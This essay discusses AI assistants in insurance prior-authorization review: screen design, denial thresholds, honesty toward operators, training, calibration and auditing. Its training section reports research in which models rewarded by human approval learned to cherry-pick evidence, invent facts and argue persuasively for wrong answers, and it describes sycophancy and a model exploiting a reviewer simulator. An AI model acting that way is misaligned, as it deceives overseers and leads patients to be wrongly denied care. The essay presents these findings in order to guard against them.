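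The better screen quotes each criterion so that the reviewer can judge whether it makes sense for this patient. Kannry and colleagues describe a scenario in which an insurer refuses to replace an 86-year-old woman's broken motorized wheelchair because nothing shows that she has tried a cane or walker. The request is later denied again because she already has a motorized wheelchair. While she waits, she falls at home and breaks her hip. A reviewer who saw either reason next to the words "her wheelchair is broken" would have had a good chance of noticing the absurdity. The screen also shows the criterion's date because, as Mello and colleagues warn, the data used to train these tools may not reflect recent changes in coverage policy.

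The assistant lists evidence for coverage first under each criterion, where a hurried reviewer is most likely to read it. This order deliberately favors coverage, and an insurer could fairly object to it. The assistant uses it because the reviewer already knows the software did not approve the request, which inclines her against coverage before she reads anything. The order misleads nobody, since both sides appear on the same screen and the insurer can tell reviewers why the evidence for coverage comes first.

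If the reviewer decides to deny and leaves the therapist's note out of her reasons, the assistant comments for the first time: "Page 31 supports criterion 1, and you did not mention it in your reasons." If she still wants to deny, she explains why the note does not change her mind. The assistant drafts a letter only after that, and uses only her reasons, so that the patient gets an explanation a clinician actually gave.

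Asking the clinician for one written reason when she denies a claim is more useful than asking her to tick a box after each page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions can teach them to confirm everything automatically. The better screen has fewer than 200 words, so she can read it in under a minute and has time to open pages 27 and 31.

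### When the assistant may suggest that criteria are unmet

Some insurers will want the assistant to say when a request appears to fail the criteria. How sure it should be before saying so depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *D* be the harm from a wrong denial, *A* the harm from a wrong approval, and *q* the probability that the care is not covered. A denial is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *D*. An approval is wrong with probability *q*, so its expected harm is *q* × *A*. Denial has the lower expected harm only when (1 − *q*) × *D* is less than *q* × *A*, so *q* must exceed *D*/(*D* + *A*).

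| Cost of a wrong denial compared with a wrong approval | Denial is cheaper only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| One quarter as much | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |
| Nineteen times as much | 95% |

Suppose a wrong denial is nine times as harmful as a wrong approval, and the assistant estimates a 70% probability that the stroke patient's extra days are not covered. If a wrong approval counts as one unit of harm, denying the days has an expected harm of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, while approving them has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The assistant should therefore not suggest that the criteria are unmet, even though they probably are.

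Many insurers will think that result is wrong, because a plan promises to cover care that meets its criteria, and a reviewer who approves care that probably fails them is arguably not applying the plan. This is a good reason to use the threshold only to limit what the assistant may suggest. Below 90%, the assistant lists the evidence without saying whether the criteria are met, and the reviewer applies the plan as she reads it.

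She can also get more information before deciding. If a phone call to the facility would settle the question, it is worth making whenever its burden is smaller than the expected harm of the better guess. At 70%, that expected harm is 0.7 times the harm of a wrong approval. The call is worth most at exactly 90%, where approving and denying look equally bad. If the missing home assessment will take two days to arrive, the insurer can cover those two days, so that the patient stays in therapy and the insurer risks two days of payment instead of seven.

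All of this depends on an accurate probability. Suppose the assistant rates a group of requests as 92% likely to fail the criteria, but only 80% of them actually do. Denying one of these requests then has an expected cost of 1.8, and approving it 0.8. The assistant would recommend denial because 92% looks safely above the threshold, even though denial has more than twice the expected cost.

The average denial in the inspector general's sample falls short of the 90% threshold, because an estimated 13% of denials were wrong and 87% were right. If a wrong denial is nine times as bad as a wrong approval, 100 such denials would do 13 × 9 = 117 units of harm, and approving all 100 would do 87. The comparison isn't firm, because the two harms are equal if 10% of denials are wrong, which is within the estimate's margin of error. It also assumes that doctors would keep sending the same requests. If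 insurers approved everything, some doctors would ask for more care that patients don't need.

### Who should set the two costs

An insurer that set *D* and *A* by itself would have a conflict of interest, because the patient bears most of the cost of a wrong denial. If a wrong denial costs the insurer only a quarter as much as a wrong approval, perhaps in appeals and complaints, it would spend least by denying care whenever the chance that the care isn't covered exceeds 20%. Nursing facilities shouldn't set the costs either, because they earn money from each extra day. Patients have the most at stake in a wrong denial but pay only a small part of the cost of each wrong approval.

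Lenert and colleagues want expert panels with patient representatives to guide AI for prior authorization. Such a panel could set the two costs if it also included someone to represent the people who pay premiums. A regulator would then need to approve and publish the figures, because an insurer could otherwise pick a panel likely to give the ones it wanted.

The panel would need different ratios for different kinds of care. A wrong denial after treatment usually leads to a dispute over money, but wrongly denying care to a man who lives alone and can't stand up without help could lead to a fall. *D* should also include harm that the insurer never sees, such as a daughter giving up work to look after him. *A* should include the risks of unnecessary treatment as well as its price.

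Any insurer whose software recommends denials above some cutoff has implicitly put a number on a missed week of therapy, distasteful as people may find that. A cutoff of *t* implies that a wrong denial is *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a wrong approval. At 60%, the ratio is only 1.5. A regulator who asks for the cutoff can work out the ratio and ask the insurer to defend it.

### When the insurer's instructions favor denial

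A fair threshold helps little if the insurer tells the assistant to leave out evidence. Suppose one of its standing instructions is "Do not include therapists' forecasts in summaries." In the stroke patient's case, this would remove the best evidence for coverage, though the instruction could have an innocent explanation, since forecasts can be wrong and facilities profit from longer stays.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) distinguishes the operator, which deploys the model, from the user, who works with it. Here the insurer is the operator, the reviewer is the user and the patient is a third party. Under the constitution, the model should treat an operator much like a fairly trusted employer and follow unexplained instructions that plausibly have a legitimate business reason. It should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harm it could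 do.

An instruction to use the plan's template, or to withhold the model's own recommendation, easily passes that test, but silently dropping page 31 does not. Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression, and here the reviewer would wrongly believe she had seen the important evidence. They also say the model should not follow the operator when doing so would mean deceiving users in harmful ways or causing significant harm to third parties. They compare the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

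An insurer could defend an assistant that offers no summary by arguing that the same document gives the model only a weak duty to volunteer information, which an operator's business reasons can outweigh. That argument wouldn't justify giving the reviewer a summary that they will wrongly take as a fair account of the file.

The assistant is still not the patient's advocate. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. An assistant that quietly exaggerated the therapist's note to protect the patient would deceive the reviewer too. If the assistant won't do part of a task, it should say so, though it need not give its reasons.

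OpenAI's rules give the insurer more control over what the assistant withholds. Under the October 2025 version, a model should by default not mislead users, developers or third parties, and OpenAI counts withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding as a form of lying. But the developer, here the insurer, can override this default with an explicit instruction, though not with a vague one. For example, "Leave out therapists' forecasts" might permit the assistant to omit page 31, but "Keep denials on target" would not. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for an August 2026 update list a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to this rule.

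Other parts of OpenAI's rules limit what an insurer could demand. Developers can't override the highest-level rules, which mostly prohibit things like causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. It is unclear whether a misleading summary that leads to a denial and then a fall would count as direct harm. OpenAI also says that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies. The model may push back politely, but it should not report the insurer to a regulator on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

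Patients should not have to depend on which developer's model their insurer bought. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described, and Anthropic adds that its document doesn't fully fit some of its specialized models. Insurers should therefore let reviewers and regulators read the assistant's standing instructions. Mello and colleagues already want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used and how.

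The assistant can often follow a questionable instruction and still be honest about it. For the stroke patient, it could leave out the forecast but tell the reviewer where to find it: "The plan's instructions exclude therapists' forecasts. Page 31 contains one." If the insurer forbids that note too, the assistant should decline to summarize the file and tell her so. She would then have to read the file herself, as Mello and colleagues would have her do in complex cases.

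## How the model could be trained and tested

Even the best screen will not help the stroke patient if the assistant overlooks page 31 of his file. How often that happens depends largely on the model's training. In the later stages of training, developers give a language model many tasks, score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This score, called the reward, largely determines what the model learns. An insurer's records offer several easy ways to set the reward, but each would teach the assistant something other than judging cases correctly.

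### What past decisions, agreement and appeals would teach

The simplest method is to reward the assistant for predicting what the insurer decided in the past. About 13% of the denials in the inspector general's sample were wrong. An assistant that copied those insurers perfectly would repeat all of these mistakes and still score 100% on a test built from their records, while one that avoided them would score lower. Mello and colleagues describe a similar problem with tools that predict whether an appeal will succeed. These tools learn from the insurer's past behavior, so if an insurer keeps upholding bad denials, the tool will predict that such denials will survive appeal.

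Rewarding the assistant when the reviewer agrees with it at least means that a clinician has considered the case, but the assistant can win agreement by being persuasive as well as by being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when human approval sets the reward. They trained a small model to answer questions about passages several thousand words long and argue for its answers. Evaluators then had three minutes, with the passage available, to decide which of two answers was correct.

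Training raised evaluators' approval of the model's answers by six to nine percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and from 47% to 70% with a second version of the reward. The model had learned to pick out favorable evidence, invent evidence and build consistent but false arguments. A reviewer who has a few minutes to check a well-argued recommendation against a long file is in much the same position as these evaluators.

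Mello and colleagues warn that some tools keep learning after release from the outputs that users accept, so staff who miss invented facts may gradually make the tool worse.

Appeals provide a better check on each case, but they cover very few denials and no approvals. If a developer treated every unappealed denial as correct, the assistant would learn to predict who doesn't appeal. It might then treat denying care to men who live alone as usually right, when those men didn't appeal because they had nobody to help them with the paperwork.

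### Answers from independent clinicians

All the better methods need files with carefully worked-out answers. Clinicians who work for neither the insurer nor the facility would read the full medical record, including pages the facility never sent. They would apply the coverage criteria as written, then record their decision and the pages that mattered most. The files should include approvals as well as denials, since an assistant trained only on denials learns nothing about wrong approvals.

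At least two clinicians should judge each file separately. If they disagree, a third can judge it too, but the developer should record how they split, not just the majority vote. When two of three clinicians would approve the extra days, the assistant should learn to be about 67% confident that the criteria are met.

If two clinicians each spent 75 minutes on every file, judging 5,000 files would take 12,500 hours and cost nearly $1.9 million at $150 an hour. Insurers could share the cost, and a regulator could keep some files secret for testing so that nobody could train a model on them.

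### Training for the reviewer's final decision

A developer could use those answers to reward the assistant for being right, but the clinician makes the decision and may get it wrong even when the assistant is right.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed training a model to either answer a case or pass it to an expert. Training aims to minimize the total error, which combines the model's mistakes on the cases it keeps with the expert's mistakes on the rest. To do this, the model should pass a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. For example, if the model is right in 90% of hip fracture cases and 70% of stroke cases, and the expert is right in 80% of both, the model should keep the hip fractures and pass the strokes to the expert.

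Training the two parts together also changes what the model learns. If the expert already handles most patients perfectly, a simple model should focus on the others, even if that lowers its average accuracy. This approach suits software that may only approve or refer claims. It doesn't cover a reviewer who sees the model's advice, because Mozannar and Sontag's expert decides referred cases alone.

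Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modeled a person who sees an AI's advice and either accepts it or works out the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one subtracts *β* points, and the effort of working out the case subtracts *λ* points. If she is right with probability *a* when she works alone, she does best to accept the advice whenever the AI's confidence is at least *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

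Under this formula, rubber-stamping can be a rational response to a bad job. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 90% of the time, and she gains one point for a right decision and loses one for a wrong decision. If checking a case loses her 0.1 points, she accepts advice only when its confidence is at least 85%. If time pressure or a penalty for disagreeing raises that loss to 1 point, her threshold falls to 40%. She then accepts all the advice, because the more likely of two answers always has a confidence of at least 50%.

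Bansal and colleagues then trained simple models to maximize the expected score of the person and AI together. Expected scores usually rose, often while the model's own accuracy fell. But scores based on whether the decisions were actually right fell on all four real datasets, which covered lending, criminal reoffending and hospital deaths. Bansal and colleagues also assumed that the person is rational, is equally accurate on every case and takes the AI's confidence at face value. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to believe that any of these assumptions hold for medical directors.

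Later work has tried to learn how people behave instead of assuming it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a trade-off in this training between advice that agrees with a person and advice that makes up for their weaknesses. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They asked people whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post, and a language model gave hints about what to look for but no verdict.

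Researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers and used them to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a post and hint. Then they rewarded the model for hints that the simulator predicted would lead to correct decisions. Finally, they tested several versions of the model on 1,277 people.

| Hints people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the model without extra training | 51.2% |
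| From a model rewarded for hints people prefer | 54.0% |
| From a model rewarded for its own correct answers | 54.7% |
| From a model rewarded using decisions by a simulated public | 55.2% |
| From a model rewarded using decisions by real people | 63.8% |

The model rewarded for its own correct answers was right 85.6% of the time, yet people who read its hints did little better than chance. Training the model to write hints people preferred also failed, even though people chose those hints over an untrained model's 62% of the time. In a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, training on real people's decisions raised accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 51.2% for hints from a prompted model.

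The participants were lay volunteers reading short posts, so the size of the gain may not carry over to medical directors. The hints also contained no verdict but usually steered people to one. When an AI had written the post, 81% of the best model's hints pointed toward AI, compared with fewer than 40% for each of the other models. Such steering helps when the model is right, but when it is wrong, its hints would steer a reviewer toward a wrong denial.

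A developer could guard against this by planting wrong findings in some training files and rewarding the assistant for the rest of the screen only if the reviewer still reaches the right decision. To earn the reward, the assistant would have to help her notice its mistakes.

### Training the model to know how sure it is

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the findings it states with 80% confidence are correct. Ordinary training works against this because a model loses nothing by always guessing confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake the same score as an admission of ignorance.

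They subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is *c* − (*q* − *c*)². Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.64 if it states 80% confidence, 0.60 if it states 100%, and 0.55 if it states 50%, so the reward is highest when stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. The penalty must have a limit because, with some unlimited penalties, a model can get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

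Damani and colleagues tested this on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, much as a facility might forget to send therapy notes. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 points after the new training. Accuracy barely changed (63.0% against 62.1%). On kinds of questions absent from the training, the gap was 46 points after ordinary training and still 21 points after the new training. An assistant calibrated on hip fractures could therefore still be overconfident about strokes.

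The assistant also has to report higher confidence in right findings than in wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. If 87% of an insurer's denials are right, an assistant that reports 87% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the reviewer decide which denials to question.

Medical versions of this training look promising. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), training a model to build structured clinical arguments cut the share of diagnoses that were wrong but highly confident from 17.4% to 3.1%. The test used only 50 cases, with five attempts at each. Part of the improvement came because the model expressed high confidence less often. 82% of its highly confident diagnoses were right, which implies that fewer than one diagnosis in five was highly confident. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026)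 trains a model to score individual sentences as well as whole reports. An insurer could do the same to mark a doubtful line in a summary, which would be more useful to a reviewer than a single score for the file.

Insurers should check how accurate a model's stated probabilities are before relying on them. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that, among answers to which models gave a probability of 90% or more, the best model was wrong on 1.7% and the worst on 12.8%. A rule that lets the assistant speak only above 90% would therefore allow a much higher error rate with some models than with others.

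### Training the model to withhold a finding

Calibration lets the reviewer know how sure the assistant is. Abstention training teaches the assistant to give no finding when it isn't sure enough. For example, training can award 1 point for a right finding, 0 for no finding, and −9 for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is *p*, giving a finding earns *p* − 9 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 90%. This penalty is appropriate if a wrong denial does nine times the harm of a wrong approval.

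A drawback is that changing the cutoff means retraining the model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by training the model to state its confidence and applying the cutoff afterwards. A panel could then use the same assistant with a 95% cutoff for nursing-facility care and a 75% cutoff for a disputed bill.

Models need this training because some answer even when no right answer is available. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still picked one of the wrong options with high confidence. An assistant reviewing coverage would make an equivalent mistake if it decided whether a man could manage at home when his file had no home assessment.

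The reward should also discourage the assistant from withholding findings unnecessarily. If it withholds them on every difficult file, it makes few mistakes but leaves the reviewer to do all the work on those files. The training files should include cases where the evidence is scattered but sufficient, and the assistant should lose points if it claims in those cases that something is missing.

### Training the model to find evidence against itself

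The assistant should also show the reviewer the best reason to doubt its finding. In the closest existing method, *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find evidence not reflected in an existing recommendation. The model receives a document and a recommendation. It earns a reward for naming facts that appear in the document and would allow a better decision than anyone could make from the recommendation alone. If no such facts exist, it earns the full reward for naming none, so the reward does not encourage it to invent objections.

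In one experiment, 232 people were shown a recommendation based on earlier ratings and judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. They were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 60.9% when they also saw facts selected by a model. Predictions from a second model were more informative in theory but did not help (48.2%). A cardiologist and an internist reviewed six heart cases and mostly found the selected facts relevant. Both said the method could help doctors list the evidence for and against a diagnosis, but the model missed one patient's history of heart problems.

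For coverage review, the assistant's own finding would replace the recommendation. Guo and colleagues suggest this kind of second pass, in which the same model looks for what it missed the first time. The main danger is that their method drops facts that seldom appear in the training documents, because it can't estimate their value reliably. The note that decides a case may be one of those facts, so the independent clinicians should mark decisive pages by hand, however unusual they are.

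### Faults that training may leave behind

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking. An assistant in coverage review could be sycophantic toward both the insurer that writes its instructions and the reviewer who types in a first opinion. In the trial where physicians typed in their own diagnoses first, GPT-4 often repeated them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that a model giving personal advice could challenge people constructively but seldom did so unprompted. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 paper which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic.

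Software can hide the reviewer's opinion from the model until it has listed its evidence. The insurer's preferences are harder to hide because they may be built into the instructions, which is one reason to test for their effect.

Overconfident wording is also common. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from one to five. Their average rating for the top diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, and was almost the same whether dermatologists found a case easy or hard. A reviewer could not use such ratings to decide which files to read closely.

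Newer models are better calibrated, at least on exam questions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested five models, and only GPT-5 was reasonably well calibrated, with confidence slightly below its accuracy. For older models, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability a model internally assigned to its answer was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than the confidence it stated. An insurer can use this probability only if the developer makes it available.

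The most important errors in summaries are omissions and inventions. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* describes one case in which a model left out new blood clots in a vein, and another in which it reported a rib fracture that the radiology report had not confirmed, apparently because the patient's age and history made one likely. The second mistake is especially worrying for insurance, because a model that fills gaps with what is typical could describe an 84-year-old as frail, or as recovering normally, without any evidence in his file.

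The evidence on AI-written requests for coverage is more reassuring. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no invented clinical facts in letters that three models wrote for 45 physician-checked scenarios. Average scores were above 97%, though the letters lacked some administrative details. But a prepared scenario is probably tidier than sixty faxed pages, and a summary that a reviewer will use to deny care has to be more complete than a letter arguing for treatment, which can omit many facts and still do its job.

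### Tests before release

A developer can look for many of these faults by changing one thing in a file and comparing the assistant's output before and after. The table uses the stroke patient's file.

| Change | What the assistant should do | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| His race, age or sex, where no criterion depends on it | List the same findings and pages | It drops the therapist's forecast when he is older |
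| Remove page 31 | Report that a recent therapy assessment is missing | It still states whether he needs daily therapy |
| Put page 31 back | List it as evidence for criterion 1 | It says only "Therapy notes reviewed" |
| Add "The plan wants fewer approvals this quarter" to the instructions | Change nothing | It lists more evidence against coverage |
| Add "I think we should deny this" from the reviewer | Change nothing | It no longer mentions page 31 |

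For the first test, a clinician should confirm that no criterion in the file depends on the detail the developer changes, since age and sex sometimes matter medically. The developer also has to change every trace of that detail, because a file that calls the patient a woman on page 1 and mentions his prostate on page 12 tests only how the assistant handles a contradiction.

A language model can give different answers when run twice on the same file, so the developer needs to measure how often this happens as a baseline. If the findings change in 4% of repeat runs with an identical file and in 7% of runs after a change of race, race probably accounts for about three percentage points. The direction of the changes also matters, because a model that becomes stricter toward Black patients in 30 files and more lenient in 5 has a worse problem than one whose 35 changes are split about evenly.

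The number of files limits what a clean result can prove. If the assistant passes on all 300 files in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or about 41,000 files across a year's Medicare Advantage denials. The decisive-note test in particular needs far more than a few dozen files.

Citations need a separate check with two steps. A tester first checks whether each cited page supports the claim, which catches invented facts. She then looks for other pages that contradict the claim or change its meaning. A summary that correctly cites page 27 for the stroke patient's walk passes the first step, but it fails the second if it leaves out page 31. Software can do much of the first step, but the second requires someone who has read the whole file. The independent clinicians' lists of important pages would make the second step much faster.

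### A bias study of one company's system

Published tests of working prior authorization systems are rare. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, March 2026) reports one. All three work for Anterior, which makes the system, so this is a developer's test of its own product.

The system uses language models together with fixed rules to compare a patient's records with an insurer's guideline. It then recommends either approval or referral to a person, never denial. Selvaraj and colleagues tested a single frozen version of the system on 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines. Registered nurses had also reviewed every case, and the researchers treated the nurses' decisions as correct.

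The system and the nurses agreed on 94% of cases. The system approved 230 requests that the nurses would have referred (3.2% of all cases) and referred 203 that they would have approved (2.8%). The study compared groups by combined error rate rather than approval rate, because guidelines can legitimately treat groups differently. A difference counted as negligible if its whole confidence interval was within five percentage points of zero.

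| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Aged 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | +0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) |

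The differences stayed small after the researchers adjusted for the guideline and other patient characteristics. But the adjusted intervals for race extended beyond five points, and Selvaraj and colleagues call that result inconclusive. The files recorded race for only 13% of patients, about 164 of whom were not white. Even before adjustment, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

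The results for sex and age are fairly good evidence that the system's total error rate did not differ much between those groups, but weaker evidence that the system is fair. A five-point tolerance is wide when the average error rate is 6%, since rates of 6% and 10% could count as equivalent in a large enough study. The total rate can also hide differences in the type of error. If one group had 5% unnecessary referrals and 1% mistaken approvals, and another had the reverse, both would have a 6% error rate, but the first group would wait for care far more often.

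Using nurses' decisions as the right answers has the same weakness as training on past decisions. If the nurses were stricter with some patients and the system copied them, the study would count that as agreement. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses' decisions may contain bias. They do not say whether the nurses saw the system's recommendation before deciding. Seeing it could have raised the agreement rate.

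The age groups are too broad for Medicare because they put a 52-year-old with a 90-year-old. Changing only the patient's age or race in the same files would have been a more direct test and would not have depended on how often the records mention race. Still, Anterior published enough detail for outsiders to find these problems, and Selvaraj and colleagues themselves call for independent audits.

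### Simulated reviewers

Training an assistant by rewarding it for the reviewer's final decision takes thousands of decisions. If medical directors spent ten minutes on each of the 21,263 decisions that Shu and colleagues collected, their time would cost about $530,000 at $150 an hour. Having a language model play the reviewer would cost almost nothing.

Shu and colleagues tried this, but the simulated people were far too capable. Given the same posts and hints, the language model was right 76.4% of the time and real people 51.3%. The researchers think the model already knew how to recognize AI writing, so it did not need good hints. A simulated medical director would have a similar advantage. It reads all sixty pages in seconds, doesn't get tired and has no productivity target, so it might catch an omission that a real reviewer would miss. An assistant trained with it would learn that such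 omissions do no harm.

A simulator built from real people's decisions is better but can also mislead. Shu and colleagues' simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with hints from their best model, but they were right 63.7% of the time. For the model trained on a simulated public, the predicted and actual figures were both 55.1%. The simulator overestimated the one model that had trained against it, probably because that model had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human approval.

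If an insurer's reviewers rubber-stamp nearly every file, a simulator trained on their decisions will predict that they sign no matter what the screen shows. Every version of the assistant will then earn about the same reward on a given file, so training won't favor good summaries over bad ones. The insurer would have to give reviewers enough time and freedom to disagree before their decisions could be useful for training.

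Simulated reviewers are still useful for rough comparisons. When two hints for the same post had led to clearly different results, Shu and colleagues' simulator picked the better one 72% of the time. An insurer with twenty draft screens could use a simulator to discard the worst, then compare the rest by having real clinicians use them on files that independent experts have already judged.

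## How an auditor can tell real review from a signature

Even with a good screen and a well-tested assistant, a reviewer may sign whatever she sees. An auditor checking for this will usually get the override rate first, but can't use that rate alone to tell careful reviewers from those who override at random.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose an assistant recommends 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. One team of reviewers reads the files and rejects 20 recommendations, all of them wrong. Another team rejects 20 at random, perhaps because its manager expects some disagreement, and catches about one wrong denial. Both teams have an override rate of 2%, but the first sends out 30 wrong denials and the second about 49.

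The override rate also changes when the software does. If a new version makes only ten mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, perfect reviewers will override 1% of them, so a falling rate can mean better software or less careful reviewers.

The override rate limits how many mistakes reviewers can have caught, because they can't catch more wrong recommendations than they reject. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 2%, they have caught at most 40% of the mistakes. To calculate this share, the auditor needs an independent estimate of how often the assistant is wrong.

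NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) includes minutes of an August meeting at which Edin Imsirovic, of the credit rating agency AM Best, told state regulators he thought a company should be able to show human oversight with an example of a person who challenged the AI's result, changed it or stopped the process. He said that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, and he has seen little documentation. An example is better evidence than that assurance, but a team that made its decisions at random could also supply 20 examples.

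An auditor can tell the two teams apart most quickly by rereading the 20 recommendations that each rejected. At 75 minutes a file, that takes a clinician 25 hours per team. She would find that the careful team was right to reject all 20 and the random team was right about one. Finding the 30 wrong denials that the careful team signed takes more work.

### Time on file and pages opened

Review software can record when a reviewer opens a file, which pages she displays and for how long, and when she signs. An auditor should ask for these raw logs, along with a copy of what the assistant showed her. The share of denials that took less than a minute is more useful than the average time, which a few long reviews can raise.

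Logs show whether the reviewer had the opportunity to judge the case. If she denied the stroke patient's extra days without opening page 31, she cannot have read the therapist's note itself. Even if she had the page open for 40 seconds, the auditor doesn't know what she made of it. In Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, readers looked at the missed cancers almost as much with AI as without it, yet detected far fewer of them with AI.

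An auditor learns more by comparing how long one reviewer spends on different files. A clinician who is weighing the evidence will usually take longer when it conflicts. If she spends 90 seconds on both a five-page file and a sixty-page one, she is probably not reading the longer one.

Reviewers can easily game logs by leaving a file open during a phone call or clicking through every page, so auditors should use logs only to identify denials that nobody could have reviewed properly.

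### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test file with a known right answer that the auditor places among real files to see whether the reviewer catches a wrong recommendation. Independent clinicians prepare a file in which the patient qualifies for the care. The auditor then plants an error in the assistant's output, such as a recommended denial or an evidence list that omits the most important page, and counts how often reviewers deny the request.

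The test directly estimates *w*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept. It must also include files in which the recommended denial is right, because otherwise a reviewer who approved every claim would get a perfect score.

If reviewers accept a share *w* of the wrong recommendations in *n* seeded cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*w* × (1 − *w*)/*n*). It is largest when *w* is 50%.

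| Seeded cases with wrong advice | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 22 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 percentage points |
| 400 | 5 percentage points |

A hundred cases are enough to distinguish a team that signs 20% of wrong denials from one that signs 60%. Twenty cases are too few to tell much about an individual reviewer, so auditors should judge the team. The true margin of error is somewhat wider when a few reviewers handle all the cases, because each person's decisions tend to follow the same habits.

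The files are expensive to prepare, but not prohibitively so. If two clinicians each spent 75 minutes on every file, preparing 100 cases with wrong advice and 100 with right advice would take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at $150 an hour. Spread over a year, the 200 files would make up less than 2% of the work of a team that decides 1,000 real files a month.

Airport security has used a similar method, called threat image projection, for years. Software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then notifies her that it was a test. The method transfers imperfectly to claims review because competent clinicians may disagree about ten more days in a nursing facility, while a gun is either in the picture or not. Seeded cases have to be files on which independent clinicians agreed, so they are probably easier than the real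 files on which reviewers make mistakes. A team's miss rate on borderline files is therefore likely to be higher than its miss rate on the test.

Seeded cases, which are files with a planted error, are hard to game as long as nobody recognizes them. Reviewers may notice that a file is too tidy, or that the patient's membership number doesn't exist, and warn their colleagues. An insurer that writes its own tests could also make them too easy by planting only blatant errors. The auditor should instead build the cases from closed files with the names and dates changed, plant mistakes that the assistant has made before, and keep the cases secret. The auditor should also use them rarely, because reviewers who often see planted errors will be more alert than usual.

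### Protecting patients and reviewers

No planted error may reach a patient. This rules out adding a wrong recommendation to a real pending request, even if someone plans to correct it afterwards. Airport software can delete the false gun from the screen, but correcting a recommended denial doesn't erase it from the reviewer's memory. The whole file has to be a test, with a hidden mark that stops the insurer's systems from sending a letter, changing a payment or counting the decision in official statistics. Someone should check that the mark works before each batch enters the queue. The insurer also has to allow staff time for the tests so that real patients don't wait longer.

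Reviewers should know that tests occur, but not which files are tests. If they discovered secret testing, they would reasonably see it as a trap and might become less willing to admit mistakes. Announcing the tests will probably make reviewers more careful, so the measured miss rate will be lower than the rate before the announcement. This makes the earlier rate harder for the auditor to estimate, but patients benefit for at least as long as the extra care lasts. Once a reviewer has decided a seeded case, the software can show her the right answer. Medical directors seldom learn that a denial was wrong, so this may be the only prompt feedback they get.

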